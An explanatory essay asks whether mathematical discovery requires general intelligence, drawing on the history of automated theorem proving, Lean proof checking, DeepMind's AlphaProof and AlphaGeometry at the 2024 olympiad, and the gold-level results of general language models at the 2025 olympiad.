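# Mathematical research as a test of whether discovery needs general intelligence

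## What the claim says and how mathematics can test it

Mathematical research means finding statements worth proving and then proving them. Computers have done parts of this work since the 1950s, and AI researchers have used it to judge their machines' progress throughout that time. Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and J. C. Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist, a program that searched for proofs in symbolic logic. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that many people consider it the first true AI program. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), it proved 38 theorems from the second chapter of Russell and Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, all of which the two had already proved.

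In a lecture that Simon gave in 1957 and *Operations Research* printed early in 1958, Newell and Simon forecast that a computer would find and prove an important new theorem within ten years. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) quotes the whole list of forecasts, which also includes a computer becoming world chess champion. Chess took until 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov. Decades after the theorem forecast, Colton concluded in *Computational Discovery in Pure Mathematics* that no computer had yet both discovered and proved a theorem that mathematicians accept as important.

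Many people add to forecasts of this kind the idea that a machine can make real discoveries only if it has general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and perform well across most intellectual tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A narrow system, such as Deep Blue, can do little beyond the one kind of task its makers built or trained it for. A general-purpose model is a language model (a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce more text) that people use for many tasks, whether or not it has general intelligence. Researchers call a task AI-complete if they think only a machine with general intelligence could do it. The term is informal and has a poor record. Machine translation used to be a standard example, but language models now translate, and people still disagree about whether those models are generally intelligent.

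There are reasons to think discovery might need general intelligence. A person who settles a major open question has usually had to judge which lines of attack were promising, learn new material, invent something and keep a long argument straight. It is also hard to know in advance what a proof will need. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. A schoolchild can understand that statement, but Andrew Wiles's proof uses modular forms and Galois representations, subjects that did not exist in Fermat's day. So perhaps only a very broad mind can count on having the right idea. But a machine may have some of the abilities that occur together in people without having the others, as chess programs do. Working across mathematics also takes much less breadth than handling most intellectual tasks.

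### Necessary, sufficient, or just how it happened

People conflate three claims about general intelligence and discovery. The first is that general intelligence is necessary, so any system that makes a discovery must be generally intelligent. The second is that it is sufficient, so any system that has it will make discoveries. The third is the historical observation that the systems which made discoveries happened to be generally intelligent.

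A single counterexample refutes the necessity claim, at least for the task in question, and there were counterexamples well before language models. *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty* (Dean and Naibo, 2024) discusses two programs that settled open problems. An automated theorem prover settled the Robbins problem, a question about Boolean algebras, in the 1990s. A SAT solver, which looks for true-or-false values that satisfy a long list of logical constraints, settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem in 2016. Neither program could do much else. Dean and Naibo quote a 1996 press report saying that the Robbins proof "would have been called creative if a human had thought of it". If "discovery" covers any new answer to an open question, the necessity claim has been false for about thirty years.

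The claim's defenders can reply that these were not real discoveries, and Dean and Naibo offer some support for this. They classify both results as brute force, meaning refined versions of generating candidates and testing them. They add that the results have a simple logical form, because each asserts, in effect, that there is a finite object which a computer can check. I think that description is fair, but the reply changes the claim to one that only some discoveries need general intelligence. It is then up to the defenders to say which ones before a machine makes them, because otherwise they can call every success brute force in retrospect.

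A success by a general-purpose model is weak evidence that discovery needs general intelligence. The Washington Post reported that an OpenAI model had solved an eighty-year-old problem posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, said that it was a general model which nobody had tuned for mathematics. Even if all of that is right, it doesn't show that the problem required a general model, just as a translation of a French letter by someone who speaks nine languages doesn't show that the task required all nine. Stronger evidence would be a pattern of narrow systems failing where general ones succeed, even after people have put comparable money and effort into the narrow ones. That evidence would still be inductive, and a single successful narrow system could overturn it.

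Some proposed tests for general intelligence also rely on the necessity claim. Demis Hassabis, who heads the laboratory Google DeepMind, suggests training a system only on what people knew around 1911 and seeing whether it arrives at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying, "If that is possible, that would be AGI" (artificial general intelligence). This inference works only if nothing less than general intelligence could have made the discovery. He is more careful in *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), where he wants several examples of invention and also an exhaustive search for gaps in the system's abilities. He observes there that current models solve olympiad problems but make mistakes in elementary mathematics when someone words the question slightly differently. If a model like that makes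 a real discovery, anyone who holds the necessity claim has to either give it up or credit the model with general intelligence despite those gaps.

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) grades systems separately on depth, meaning how well they perform, and breadth, meaning the range of tasks they can do. The separation is helpful because a discovery is evidence of depth in some area but doesn't show how broad a system's abilities are.

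The claim that general intelligence is sufficient for discovery is easier to reject, because most people have general intelligence and never prove a new theorem. Dean and Naibo also describe a theoretical limit on what algorithms can decide. Given a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics, a machine can list every possible proof in turn, so it will eventually find a proof of any statement that has one. If a statement has no proof, the machine may search forever, and the work of Gödel, Church and Turing implies that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every statement, whether a proof exists. Dean and Naibo conclude that settling open questions will stay hard for computers for much the same reason that it is hard for us. But a theorem about all statements predicts very little about any particular one, and they acknowledge that the reach of their conclusion is unclear because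 the questions mathematicians choose to work on may be easier, or harder, than arbitrary ones.

### The steps of research

"Doing mathematics" is too broad a description to test, because it covers several kinds of work, as a small example from Colton's survey shows. Take a whole number, draw a dot for each of its divisors, and join two dots whenever one divides the other. Colton wanted to know which numbers let you draw this picture without any lines crossing. He noticed that the answer depends only on the pattern of exponents in the number's prime factorisation, and that if a number fails, so do all its multiples. He then used Maple, a program for algebraic calculation, to list the result for each number from 1 to 100. The number 30 fails, which rules out every number with three or more different prime factors. So does 16, whose five divisors (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) all connect to one another.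 The final theorem is that the picture can be drawn without crossings only for 1 and for numbers of the form p, p², p³, pq and p²q, where p and q are different primes.

Colton used Maple for the laborious part, but he chose the question, found the approach and saw what the output meant. He reports that he never had a conjecture and then set out to prove it, because the statement and the proof developed together. Any list of steps is therefore a simplification, but this one is usable: choosing a question, conjecturing an answer, finding an approach, proving, checking, explaining the result to others, and building theory, that is, the concepts and methods that later work uses. The theory can matter more than the theorem that prompted it. Galois introduced the notion of a group while showing that certain polynomial equations have no general solution of the usual kind, and Colton judges that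 the notion mattered more in the long run than the result.

Several writers think the hard part comes at the beginning of that list. Hassabis calls asking the right question the hardest part of science, and thinks coming up with something like the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem somebody has already posed. TechTalks' *Can AI make scientific discoveries?* (2024) describes a similar argument by Harvard researchers that present systems solve only the "easy problem" of science and cannot yet find the problem itself. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* (2026) emphasizes the middle of the process. It argues that researchers keep reformulating their questions and creating new concepts as they try to prove things, so a prover alone is not an autonomous mathematical intelligence.

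The claim that discovery needs general intelligence may be true of some steps in mathematical research and false of others. If a narrow theorem prover settles a famous conjecture, it shows that proving the conjecture did not take general intelligence, but leaves open whether posing it did. A defender of the claim can reasonably argue that posing it did, provided she stops calling proof the decisive test.

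### What a proof assistant checks

Mathematics suits this kind of test because its answers are unusually easy to check, though some proofs are still hard to check. According to The Indian Express, referees spent years on Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, and could not certify all of it. Hales then turned to a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language. Lean, which Leonardo de Moura released in 2013, is now the most widely used proof assistant. Here is a Lean proof that the sum of two even numbers is even.

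```lean
theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat)
    (ha : ∃ r, a = 2 * r) (hb : ∃ s, b = 2 * s) :
    ∃ t, a + b = 2 * t := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

Everything before `:= by` is the statement that if a natural number a is twice some number r, and a natural number b is twice some number s, then a + b is twice some number t (the sign ∃ means "there exists"). The remaining lines are the proof. The two `obtain` lines extract r and s from the assumptions, and the last line uses r + s as t. That leaves the equation 2r + 2s = 2(r + s), which is proved by `omega`, an automatic routine for whole-number arithmetic.

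Lean expands these lines into a fully explicit proof and passes it to the kernel, the small trusted part of the software that accepts or rejects proofs. The kernel checks each step against fixed logical rules. It would reject a bad step whether it came from a professor, a student, a language model or a bug in `omega`. If you replace `r + s` with `r * s`, Lean reports an error. In practice nobody would write this proof out, because one line can cite the result from Mathlib, the shared library of definitions and proved theorems that Lean proofs build on.

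The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement matches what its author meant, or whether the statement is interesting. As the mathematician Alex Kontorovich points out in the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification*, Lean will certify that 17 plus 18 equals 35, but mathematicians have to decide what is interesting.

Automatic checking also matters because developers can use it to train models. A verifiable reward is a training signal that a model receives automatically when its answer passes a check. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks each one as a pass or a fail, and training makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. The check can be as crude as comparing a final number with a known answer, or as strict as the Lean kernel. A check can also guide a search without further training. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) describes a loop in which a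 model proposes pieces of code, a program scores them, and the loop improves the best. In both cases a system can become very good at whatever the check measures without becoming good at anything else, which is how one would expect a narrow discoverer to develop. But only some steps of research have such checks. *Discovering mathematical concepts through a multi-agent system* expresses doubt that anyone can specify, in general, the qualities people value in mathematics as something for a machine to optimise.

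### Four questions to ask of a result

*Mathematics: the Rise of the Machines* (2025) describes an attempt at a formal standard for machine discovery. The discovery must be automatic, with no human involvement in choosing the data, the literature or the algorithm; a human expert must be able to understand it; and it must matter to other researchers. The first condition is too blunt for testing the necessity claim, because it doesn't distinguish a program that finds a surprising proof of a conjecture someone gave it from a pocket calculator. Both fail. Questions that allow for degrees of automation are more useful for this purpose.

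1. How broad was the system? A discovery by a narrow system counts directly against necessity. With a general-purpose model one also has to ask whether its developers trained it specially for mathematics, and what tools they gave it.

2. Who chose the problem and the approach? If a mathematician picked the question and suggested the method, the machine's success covers the remaining steps and no more. This is often the hardest thing to establish afterwards. RAND's *We'll Be Arguing for Years Whether Large Language Models Can Make New Scientific Discoveries* (2025) predicted that, as researchers pass ideas back and forth with models, it would become difficult to say how much credit belongs to the model.

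3. What checked the answer? It might be the Lean kernel, a program that computes a score, expert readers, or so far nobody. The answer affects how much to believe the result. It also matters whether the system could use the check while it worked, because thousands of attempts with instant feedback are a different achievement from one attempt without any.

4. Was the result new? In October 2025 people announced that OpenAI's model GPT-5 had solved Erdős problems whose answers were already in print. Finding a forgotten paper is useful, but it is a test of search. Novelty is also a low bar taken alone, since, as RAND notes, anyone can chain a few known facts together and get a correct statement that nobody has written down before. Colton's definition of a discovery asks for importance too, and on that mathematicians can disagree even when the proof is beyond dispute.

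## Two specialised systems at the 2024 olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad is an annual contest for school pupils that has run since 1959. Each country may send up to six contestants, who have two sittings of four and a half hours each to solve six problems from algebra, combinatorics (the study of counting and arranging), geometry and number theory. Each problem is worth seven points, with partial credit available, for a maximum score of 42. The problem-setters already have solutions, so nobody can make a discovery at the contest. But contestants must prove things they have never seen before, and nearly all of them fail to solve the hardest problems.

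In July 2024 more than 600 students from nearly 110 countries competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad in Bath, England, according to Scientific American's *AI Reaches Silver-Medal Level at This Year's Math Olympiad* (2024). Google DeepMind gave the same six problems to its systems AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which solves plane geometry problems. Together they solved four problems and scored 28 points, one point below the gold threshold of 29, which 58 of the 609 contestants reached, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025), the full account of AlphaProof published sixteen months later, breaks down the results by problem.

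| Problem | Subject | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 2 | Number theory | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days |
| 3 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | |
| 4 | Geometry | Solved by AlphaGeometry 2 | 19 seconds |
| 5 | Combinatorics | Unsolved | |
| 6 | Algebra | Solved by AlphaProof | 2–3 days |

Problem 6 was the hardest of the year, and only five contestants solved it. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, and Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the problems, gave the machines' four solutions full marks. But the comparison with a silver medallist covers only points. On the same hardware and within the contestants' time limit, the two systems would have scored seven points.

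A general-purpose Gemini model reached the gold standard a year later (Luong and Lockhart, 2025, *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*). AlphaProof has since become a tool for an agent that works on open problems. The 2024 result still matters here because the two systems were so specialised.

### Translating the problems and guessing the answers

Neither system could read the question paper. Lean experts translated the five problems outside geometry by hand as soon as the paper came out, and their first attempts at Problem 5 failed for a whole day. The judges had accepted this arrangement because they mainly wanted to know whether the system could solve formally stated problems. Human translation probably didn't decide AlphaProof's score, because an automatic translator that Hubert and colleagues ran as a side experiment correctly formalised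 Problems 1, 2 and 6, the three that AlphaProof solved.

Four of the five problems asked for an answer as well as a proof. Problem 1, for example, asks for every real number α such that, for every positive integer n, the sum ⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊nα⌋ is a multiple of n, where ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down to a whole number. (The answer is the even integers.) AlphaProof needs a definite statement to prove, so a person or another system has to supply the answer first. The team used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a general-purpose model that could also run Python code, to write 500 candidate answers. AlphaProof then spent up to ten minutes trying to refute each one. The candidate "all integers" fails at α = 1 and n = 2, because 1 + 2 is not a multiple of 2.

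This sifting removed 99% of the wrong candidates for Problem 1 and 98% for Problem 2, but only 7% for Problem 6. Gemini's guesses included the right answer for each of these problems. Conjecturing an answer is one step of research, and here a general-purpose model did it by making many guesses, which were then filtered.

### How AlphaProof learns and searches

AlphaProof's designers set up proving as a single-player game. A position consists of the assumptions so far and the remaining goals, which Lean displays partway through a proof. A move is a tactic, an instruction to Lean such as `omega` or the `obtain` lines in the earlier proof about even numbers. Lean either rejects the tactic or carries it out and returns the new position. Each tactic takes one point off the score, which favours short proofs. The player wins when no goals remain and the kernel accepts the finished proof.

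A neural network with three billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes any position and outputs plausible tactics and an estimate of how many more tactics the proof will need. The developers first trained it to predict text, using about 300 billion tokens (fragments of words) of public code and mathematics. They then trained it to imitate about 300,000 steps from the human proofs in Mathlib. After that it learned from its own attempts, which required far more problems than people had written in Lean.

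To get training problems, the team adapted Gemini 1.5 Pro to translate about a million problems from ordinary language into about 80 million Lean statements. Many translations were wrong. On a test set of 50 olympiad problems, the translator got 60% right at the first attempt. A wrong translation would be a serious problem in an exam, but it does little harm in training because it is still a definite statement that one can try to prove or refute. The training program chooses at random each time whether to try to prove the statement or refute it.

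The training loop works like this:

1. A scheduler hands out statements, favouring new ones and ones that AlphaProof solves only some of the time. It allows more search for statements that have recently resisted.
2. AlphaProof searches for a proof or a disproof.
3. If Lean accepts the result, its steps join the training data. The program discards failed attempts.
4. The network trains on the successful steps, mixed with some from Mathlib, and guides the next round of searches.

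This loop used about 80,000 chip-days on Google's AI chips, or 20 days on 4,000 chips. The translation took roughly another 100,000 chip-days.

The search itself grows a tree of positions. At each position it follows the tactic *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · π(a)^(1/τ) · √N / (n(a) + 1)

Here π(a) is the probability that the network assigns to the tactic, n(a) is how often the search has tried it, and N is how often the search has tried any tactic from this position. The exploration factor c and the temperature τ control how widely the search ranges. Q(a) equals γ^(T−1), where T is the estimated number of tactics needed to finish the proof, counting this one, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.9, a tactic that finishes the proof would have Q = 1, and one that leaves ten more to go would have Q of about 0.35. The first term therefore favours tactics that seem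 close to a proof, and the second favours tactics that the network rates highly but the search has rarely tried. When a tactic splits a goal into several parts, AlphaProof has to prove all of them, so it rates the position by its hardest part and gives that part priority.

For the hardest problems, the developers rerun the whole training loop on the problem itself. Gemini writes variants of it, such as special cases, generalisations and possible intermediate steps, and promising variants serve as seeds for more. This produces hundreds of thousands of Lean statements for a single problem. A copy of AlphaProof trains on them alongside the original until it proves the original or runs out of time. The solutions to Problems 1, 2 and 6 came from this process, which is why they took two to three days.

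Hubert and colleagues measured how much extra computing helped AlphaProof on 258 past olympiad problems outside geometry. It solved 33% of them with an average of two chip-minutes per problem, 44% with twelve chip-hours, and 58% with 500 chip-days of training on variants. Even then it solved only 20% of the combinatorics problems, against 76% in number theory and 73% in algebra, so its two failures in 2024, both in combinatorics, were to be expected. Part of the reason may be that combinatorics is awkward to express in Lean. The automatic translator got only a third of its combinatorics test problems right, against 81% in algebra, and human experts also had trouble expressing Problem 5 in Lean.

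### How AlphaGeometry finds a missing point

Mathlib then lacked much of the geometry that olympiads use, including incircles, so Problem 4 went to a separate system. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced that system's predecessor, AlphaGeometry, in January 2024. AlphaGeometry alternates between a symbolic engine and a language model. The engine applies a fixed list of geometric rules and solves linear equations between angles, lengths and ratios until nothing new follows. If it hasn't proved the goal, the model proposes a point to add to the diagram, and the engine runs again.

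A small example is the theorem that a triangle with two equal sides has two equal angles. In *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2*, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) write the conclusion in the system's language as follows.

```
eqangle b a b c c b c a
```

This means that the angle between BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA. The assumptions, a triangle ABC with AB = AC, come before it in the same notation. In Trinh and colleagues' illustration, the engine cannot reach the goal from these three points alone, so the language model proposes D, the midpoint of BC. The engine can then use the facts that BD = DC and that D lies on the line BC. Triangles ABD and ACD also share the side AD, and AB = AC is given, so all three pairs of sides match and the triangles are congruent. Their angles at B and C are therefore equal, and because D lies on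 BC, those are the two angles in the goal.

Problem 4 was much harder, but AlphaGeometry 2 solved it the same way. The problem involves a triangle ABC with incentre I, the centre of the circle that touches all three sides. The task is to prove that two apparently unrelated angles add up to 180°. AlphaGeometry 2 added a point E on the line BI such that the angle AEB is a right angle. This created new pairs of similar triangles, which allowed the engine to complete the proof. Chervonyi and colleagues say that a human contestant would typically use trigonometry or complex numbers.

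The language model learned to propose such points without seeing any human proofs. The developers generated random diagrams, ran the engine on each one, and traced every fact it deduced back to the smallest set of assumptions that would give it. When a proof used a point that the resulting theorem didn't mention, that point became an example of an auxiliary construction. This gave 100 million theorems, about 9 million of them with auxiliary points. The first AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 past olympiad problems, against 14 for the engine alone. AlphaGeometry 2 had a faster engine, more training data and a richer formal language. It solved 42 of the 50 formal problems that its developers made from the olympiads of 2000 to 2024, while its engine alone solved 16.

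Later work makes it harder to believe that the language model supplies an ingenuity the engine lacks, despite the results above. Chervonyi and colleagues report that their geometry experts saw "superhuman creativity" in many of the solutions. But Duan, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions*, replaced the language model with random choices of auxiliary point, ran a faster engine on ordinary processors, and solved 25 of the same 30 problems. When they favoured points where several lines or circles meet, the score rose to 28. This program has no neural network, and it solved the 2024 olympiad's geometry problem within 20 seconds.

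An older algebraic method also does well. Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s, turns a geometry problem into polynomial equations in the coordinates of its points. Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, built a purely symbolic solver around it that solved 21 problems, compared with AlphaGeometry's 25. Together, the two systems solved 27. Much of the language model's apparent advantage had come from comparison with weaker symbolic systems. Trinh and colleagues had credited Wu's method with only ten problems, and their best system with hand-written rules for adding points had solved 18.

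Choosing points at random leaves many olympiad geometry problems unsolved, however. On 409 problems that Duan and colleagues collected, which are harder on average, random choice solved 53% and their improved rules solved 70%. The first AlphaGeometry, with fewer attempts, solved 43%. The improved rules solved two of the 22 hardest problems. Duan and colleagues did not test AlphaGeometry 2 on this collection, and it may do better.

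### How narrow the systems were

AlphaGeometry 2 works only on plane geometry, and even there its formal language cannot express inequalities or problems about an unspecified number of points. Its language models use Gemini's architecture, but the developers trained some of them from scratch on artificial geometry problems. Another, which started from a Gemini model already trained on general mathematical text, did no better on the 50 problems than those trained from scratch. But it proposed somewhat different points, so it was useful in combination with the others.

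AlphaProof has a broader range. It also solved 56% of a held-out set of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates. But it produces only Lean tactics, and it depended on Gemini to translate its training problems, guess the answers and write the variants. Someone who thinks discovery needs general intelligence could argue that Gemini supplied it, but few people would say that Gemini 1.5 Pro had general intelligence. Broad models also achieved little on their own at the time. Chervonyi and colleagues report that a Gemini reasoning model and OpenAI's o1 solved none of the 50 geometry problems.

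Besides translating the problems, people decided which system got which problem and added about 100 elementary theorems and some new tactics to the version of Lean that AlphaProof used. The contest committee chose the problems, and olympiad problems, unlike open questions, are guaranteed to have a short solution. But the systems came up with the approach to each proof, and Hubert and colleagues had stopped AlphaProof's main training and fixed its settings before the problems came out.

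AlphaProof's checking was very strong. It could use Lean to check every step, and Lean's kernel verified its final proofs. AlphaGeometry relies on its own engine, which gives a weaker guarantee. Duan and colleagues found that AlphaGeometry's published proof of a 2020 olympiad problem assumes, without proof, that three points lie on a line, so they count 24 solved problems instead of 25. A human also marked the solution to the 2024 geometry problem.

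None of the four theorems was new, so the result cannot refute the claim that discovery needs general intelligence. It does weaken one argument for it, that only a broad mind could prove a hard and unfamiliar statement. AlphaProof proved a theorem that more than 99% of the contestants could not, although it had days and they had hours. Hubert and colleagues are cautious about extending this to research. They point out that olympiad problems draw on a fixed stock of known concepts, while research mathematics keeps adding new ones, and AlphaProof was not trained to add them.

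## General language models at the 2025 olympiad

In July 2025, a year after AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 fell one point short of gold, two general-purpose language models reached it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each gave an experimental model the official problem statements, untranslated, and the models wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical language instead of Lean. Both solved Problems 1 to 5 but failed on Problem 6, scoring 35 points out of 42, exactly the gold threshold. Of the 630 human contestants, 67 won gold and five got full marks.

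The OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced his company's result in a thread reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*. He said the model worked under the contestants' rules and time limits, without tools or internet access. Google's model also finished within the contest's time limit, according to Luong and Lockhart, whereas AlphaProof had needed days.

### What the companies disclosed about their methods

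Google's model was a version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which Gemini reasons for longer before answering. Gemini is a general-purpose model, but Google had prepared this version for the contest. Luong and Lockhart say the team gave it extra reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on data about multi-step reasoning, problem-solving and theorem-proving. The team also gave it a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and put general hints about olympiad problems into its instructions.

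OpenAI disclosed less. Wei said the result came from "general-purpose reinforcement learning and test-time compute scaling", not from a task-specific method. Test-time compute is the computing a model uses while it answers, rather than during training. A model can use more of it by writing out a longer chain of working, in which it tries an approach, finds a mistake and starts again, or by making many attempts in parallel. According to Profit's *Google and OpenAI AI models reach gold level scores at math olympiad*, OpenAI's model explored many lines of reasoning at once. Noam Brown, another OpenAI researcher, said this took a lot of computing but did not give the cost.

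Neither company published its procedure in detail, but the independent testing project MathArena tested models that were already public using a simple version of parallel attempts. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem, then compared them in pairs and kept the one it judged better from each pair, as in a knockout tournament, until one was left. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) reports that this improved the scores significantly. Even so, the best public model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got only 31% of the points. *AI for Mathematics* notes that this was below the bronze standard.

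The training is the least understood part. A program can check a number against an answer key, but it can't mark a written proof that way. Wei said that OpenAI had gone beyond clear-cut verifiable rewards to train the model, but he didn't say what it used instead. OpenAI may have used a second language model to mark the proofs.

Readers of Wei's announcement disagreed about how much the result meant. One objected that proofs are a poor example of a hard-to-verify task, because in principle anyone can translate them into a formal language and have software check them. Others replied that a written proof is still much harder to mark than a number, and that OpenAI's models had until then been much better at numerical problems than at proofs. The reply seems to describe what changed better than the objection does, since models had learned to write arguments that human markers accept, without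 using a proof assistant during the contest.

The objector had a better point about Wei's claim of generality. A general training method can produce a model that specializes in mathematics if the developers apply it to enough mathematics. Wei didn't say how much of the training consisted of proofs, so his statement doesn't show whether skill in other subjects helped the model at all.

Public models already had some of the ability. Epoch AI mentions a UCLA professor's claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could solve all five problems without extra training, using only a procedure for prompting it and checking its work, though nobody had independently verified this. A commenter on *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that the prompts also included hints, suggesting induction for Problem 1 and analytic geometry for Problem 2. Knowing which method to use can be a large part of solving a contest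 problem.

### Who marked the proofs

OpenAI had three former olympiad medallists mark each proof independently and then agree on a score. Google's proofs went to the olympiad's coordinators, who mark the contestants' scripts. Luong and Lockhart describe Google's result as "officially graded and certified" and quote the olympiad's president, Gregor Dolinar, who confirmed the 35 points and called the solutions "astonishing in many respects".

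Some markers objected to the word "officially". One volunteer, sragavan99 (2025), in *IMO 2025*, called such claims "misrepresentations at best", because consulting one or two markers is not the same as the contest's full process. In that process, coordinators use a confidential marking scheme, hear from the team leaders and compare notes to keep their marks consistent. The coordinator quoted in *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* says that company representatives walked around the closing party with laptops, asking for scripts to be marked on the spot. However, The Express Tribune reported that the olympiad had coordinated officially with some companies for the first time, and that its judges had certified their results.

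The scores are probably right. Both companies published their proofs, and a reader with some competition experience who went through Problems 1, 4 and 5 expected full marks, although OpenAI's solution to Problem 4 was quite roundabout. How the companies obtained the proofs is less certain. Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad* quotes Dolinar as saying that the olympiad could not validate the methods, including the computing used and any human involvement. Each company submitted one solution per problem, but it matters whether a person chose it from several attempts, since a contestant can't sit the paper many times and hand in the best script. If the model did all the choosing, that was part of its performance.

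Selective reporting is harder to rule out. A company can choose not to report that its model did badly, while the published results for contestants include even those who score zero. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist and former olympiad gold medallist, cautioned that what such a system can do depends on how it is tested. Readers took him to be asking companies to state their methods in advance.

There was also a dispute over when companies should announce their results. Edwards (2025) reports in *OpenAI jumps gun on International Math Olympiad gold medal announcement* that the organisers had asked them to wait until 28 July. OpenAI announced its result on 19 July, which sragavan99 says was within an hour of the students receiving their medals. Google followed two days later and said it had permission.

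### Five manageable problems and a very hard one

Olympiad papers usually have two problems that are easy by olympiad standards, two medium and two hard, but the 2025 paper was unusual. Evan Chen, who coaches the American team, rates the difficulty of problems on a scale that in practice runs from 5 to about 50. Epoch AI used his ratings to assess how impressive the two results were.

| Problem | Subject | Difficulty | Both models |
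|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Combinatorics with geometry | 5 | Solved |
| 2 | Geometry | 20 | Solved |
| 3 | Number theory | 25 | Solved |
| 4 | Number theory | 15 | Solved |
| 5 | Algebra | 15 | Solved |
| 6 | Combinatorics | 50 | Unsolved |

Five problems on the 2025 paper were rated 25 or lower for difficulty, which had happened only once before since 2000. The new models solved those five and failed on the sixth, which was rated above 40. AlphaProof had solved a problem rated 40 in 2024, but the 2025 paper had no problem at that level, so the new models had no chance to match that result.

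Problem 3 was the hardest that they solved. It concerns functions f from the positive whole numbers to the positive whole numbers, with the property that f(a) divides bᵃ − f(b)^f(a) for all a and b. The task is to find the smallest constant c for which f(n) is never more than cn. The obvious approach is to substitute particular values for a and b, and this soon shows that either f(n) = n for every n, or f(p) = 1 for every odd prime p. In the second case, if an odd prime r divided f(n), then setting a = n and b = r would show that r divides rⁿ − 1, which is impossible because r divides rⁿ. So f(n) has no odd prime factors and must be a power of 2. A further argument shows that f(n) is at most 4n, and an example in which f(n) = 4n for some n shows that c = 4.

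OpenAI's model followed this path in clipped, half-grammatical sentences. Epoch AI judges that all five solved problems were within the style of earlier models and that the advance was in reliability, because each model got five proofs right with a single submission.

Problem 1, the easiest for people, gave the models more trouble. It asks about covering a triangular array of points with straight lines. When the triangle is large enough, one of the lines has to run along a side. Removing that line and its points leaves a smaller triangle of the same kind, so only the smallest case needs checking. A person can see this in a picture, but the models proved it with paragraphs of algebra, which Epoch AI attributes to a lack of anything like human spatial intuition.

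Problem 6 is also about an arrangement in space. The task is to place as few rectangular tiles as possible on a grid of 2025 by 2025 squares, without overlaps, so that every row and every column has exactly one uncovered square. One natural approach, leaving the squares along a diagonal uncovered and filling the rest with strips, takes 4048 tiles. On a 4 by 4 grid it takes six tiles, but five are enough. In this picture, the letters mark the five tiles and the dots mark the uncovered squares.

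```
A . B B
A C C .
. C C D
E E . D
```

On the full grid the best arrangement needs only 2112 tiles. Finding it is hard, and then one has to prove that no other arrangement uses fewer. Epoch AI writes that the problem calls for abstraction, creativity and a long argument all at once. It infers that no language model found even the number 2112, since a correct arrangement would have earned partial credit and no AI system got any. OpenAI's model submitted no solution to Problem 6. One of the company's researchers claimed that the model had at least recognised that it didn't have the answer.

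### Lean systems reached a similar level

Two companies attempted the same contest problems with systems that wrote their proofs in Lean. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, used Seed-Prover, a language model trained to write whole Lean proofs. It proves useful intermediate statements first and revises its work when Lean reports an error. A separate engine handles geometry. ByteDance reported an official score of 30 points, enough for a silver medal, for four complete proofs and part of a fifth within three days. Seed-Prover completed the fifth after the deadline.

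Harmonic, an American start-up, used Aristotle, which combines a search for Lean proofs with a language model that plans in ordinary language and a geometry solver. Epoch AI notes that it solved the same five problems as the models from OpenAI and Google. It, too, failed on Problem 6. (Aristotle later worked on Erdős problems.)

Comparing such systems is difficult because somebody has to translate the problems into Lean. Joseph Myers published his own Lean versions on 16 July. In *IMO 2025 problem statements*, Myers (2025) argued that all systems that start from a Lean statement should use the same version. He also pointed out that all five problems outside geometry ask the solver to find an answer. If the Lean statement already contains that answer, the system only has to prove it.

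By the end of July, general-purpose models and Lean systems had solved the same five problems. The general-purpose models were faster than Seed-Prover and didn't need the problems translated into Lean, but the Lean proofs came with a much stronger guarantee of correctness. The matching results give little support to the idea that proving such theorems requires a broad system. They also don't show that breadth is useless, because the Lean systems contained language models.

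### The forecasts

Few forecasters had expected a general language model to reach gold. Wei recalled that in 2021 his doctoral supervisor, Jacob Steinhardt, asked him to predict progress by July 2025. Wei guessed that the best model would get 30% on MATH, a set of competition problems much easier than the olympiad's, and he thought everyone else was too optimistic. On the prediction site Manifold, the estimated chance of an AI gold was about 40% shortly before the announcement, down from about 85% earlier.

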